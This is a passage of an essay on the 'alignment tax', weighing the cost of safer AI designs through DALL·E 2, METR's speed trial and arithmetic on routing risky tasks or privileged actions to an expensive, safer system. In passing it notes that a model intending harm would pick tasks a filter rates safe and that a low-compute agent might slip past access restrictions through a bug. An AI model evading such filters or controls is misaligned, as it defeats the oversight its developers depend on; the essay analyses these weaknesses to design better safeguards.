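Leike worried about even a 10% tax because customers who reach a model through their own software can switch suppliers at little expense. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the rivals spread more widely. Leike acknowledged that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Nobody measured how much the safeguards reduced DALL·E 2's usefulness, so the example can't show that the threshold is near 10%.

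Customers may also fail to notice an overhead. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them 19% slower. Customers see a 10% higher price on every invoice, but a loss of time or quality can stay hidden for years, so a design with that kind of overhead might keep its users.

Some buyers care much more about performance than price. Udinmwen reported that AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An employer who spends that much to get results sooner would probably pay a 10% surcharge, or another $2,300 a day, for a safer agent that worked equally fast. The same employer might well refuse a safer agent that was cheaper but 10% slower.

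Leike would accept a tenfold or higher tax on alignment research done by AI, provided the tax is not much higher for the next generation of models than for the current one. If the 1,000% tax in his example rose to 10,000% a generation later, the alignment work would cost slightly more than the new model itself.

### Paying more only for dangerous work

A developer could also restrict an expensive design to the work that calls for it. Supporters of costly but very safe AI systems argued in 2026 that objections to a high alignment tax usually assume that it applies to every task. If a share s of equally costly tasks goes to a design that costs m times as much, the total cost rises to

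1 + s·(m − 1)

times the original. At 100 times the cost on 1% of tasks, the total is 1.99, so it about doubles. On 0.1% of tasks, the total rises by only 10%, which is where Leike thought a competitive market might start to object.

The assumption that all tasks cost the same is doubtful. Supporters of this approach count developing new frontier models among the critical tasks, which is some of the most expensive work there is. If the dangerous 1% of tasks account for 10% of spending, total spending rises to 10.9 times the original.

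The developer also has to recognise dangerous tasks before assigning them, and false alarms quickly become the main expense. Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous, a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones, and the expensive design costs 100 times as much as the ordinary one. With no false alarms, the total cost rises by about 10%. If the filter also flags 1% of the harmless tasks, it sends about ten harmless tasks to the expensive design for every dangerous one, and the total cost roughly doubles. If it flags 10% of them, the total is about 11 times the original. In a million tasks, the filter would still miss ten dangerous ones, and lowering that number usually means flagging more harmless tasks.

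Some dangers can't be recognised in advance, however much effort goes into looking for them. An agent may start on a routine repair and find a password halfway through. A person with bad intentions can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless, and a model that meant to cause harm would have good reason to choose a task the filter classifies as safe. People may also be poor at foreseeing danger. In METR's first trial, developers who knew their projects well still misjudged whether AI would save them time, though danger may be easier to judge than speed.

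A more robust version of the proposal restricts access instead of sorting tasks. Companies already do this with money by letting a few trusted employees make payments from the bank account and having everyone else send them requests. A developer could likewise let low-compute agents do the ordinary work and give only the compute-intensive design the power to move funds, change security settings or start a training run. If one step in 1,000 is a request for one of these actions and handling it takes 100 times the compute of an ordinary step, the overhead is again about 10%. The developer doesn't have to predict which tasks will be dangerous, although the compute-intensive system must still judge each request. The arrangement fails if a low-compute agent can bypass the restriction through a bug in the software that enforces it, so that software is a good candidate for formal verification.
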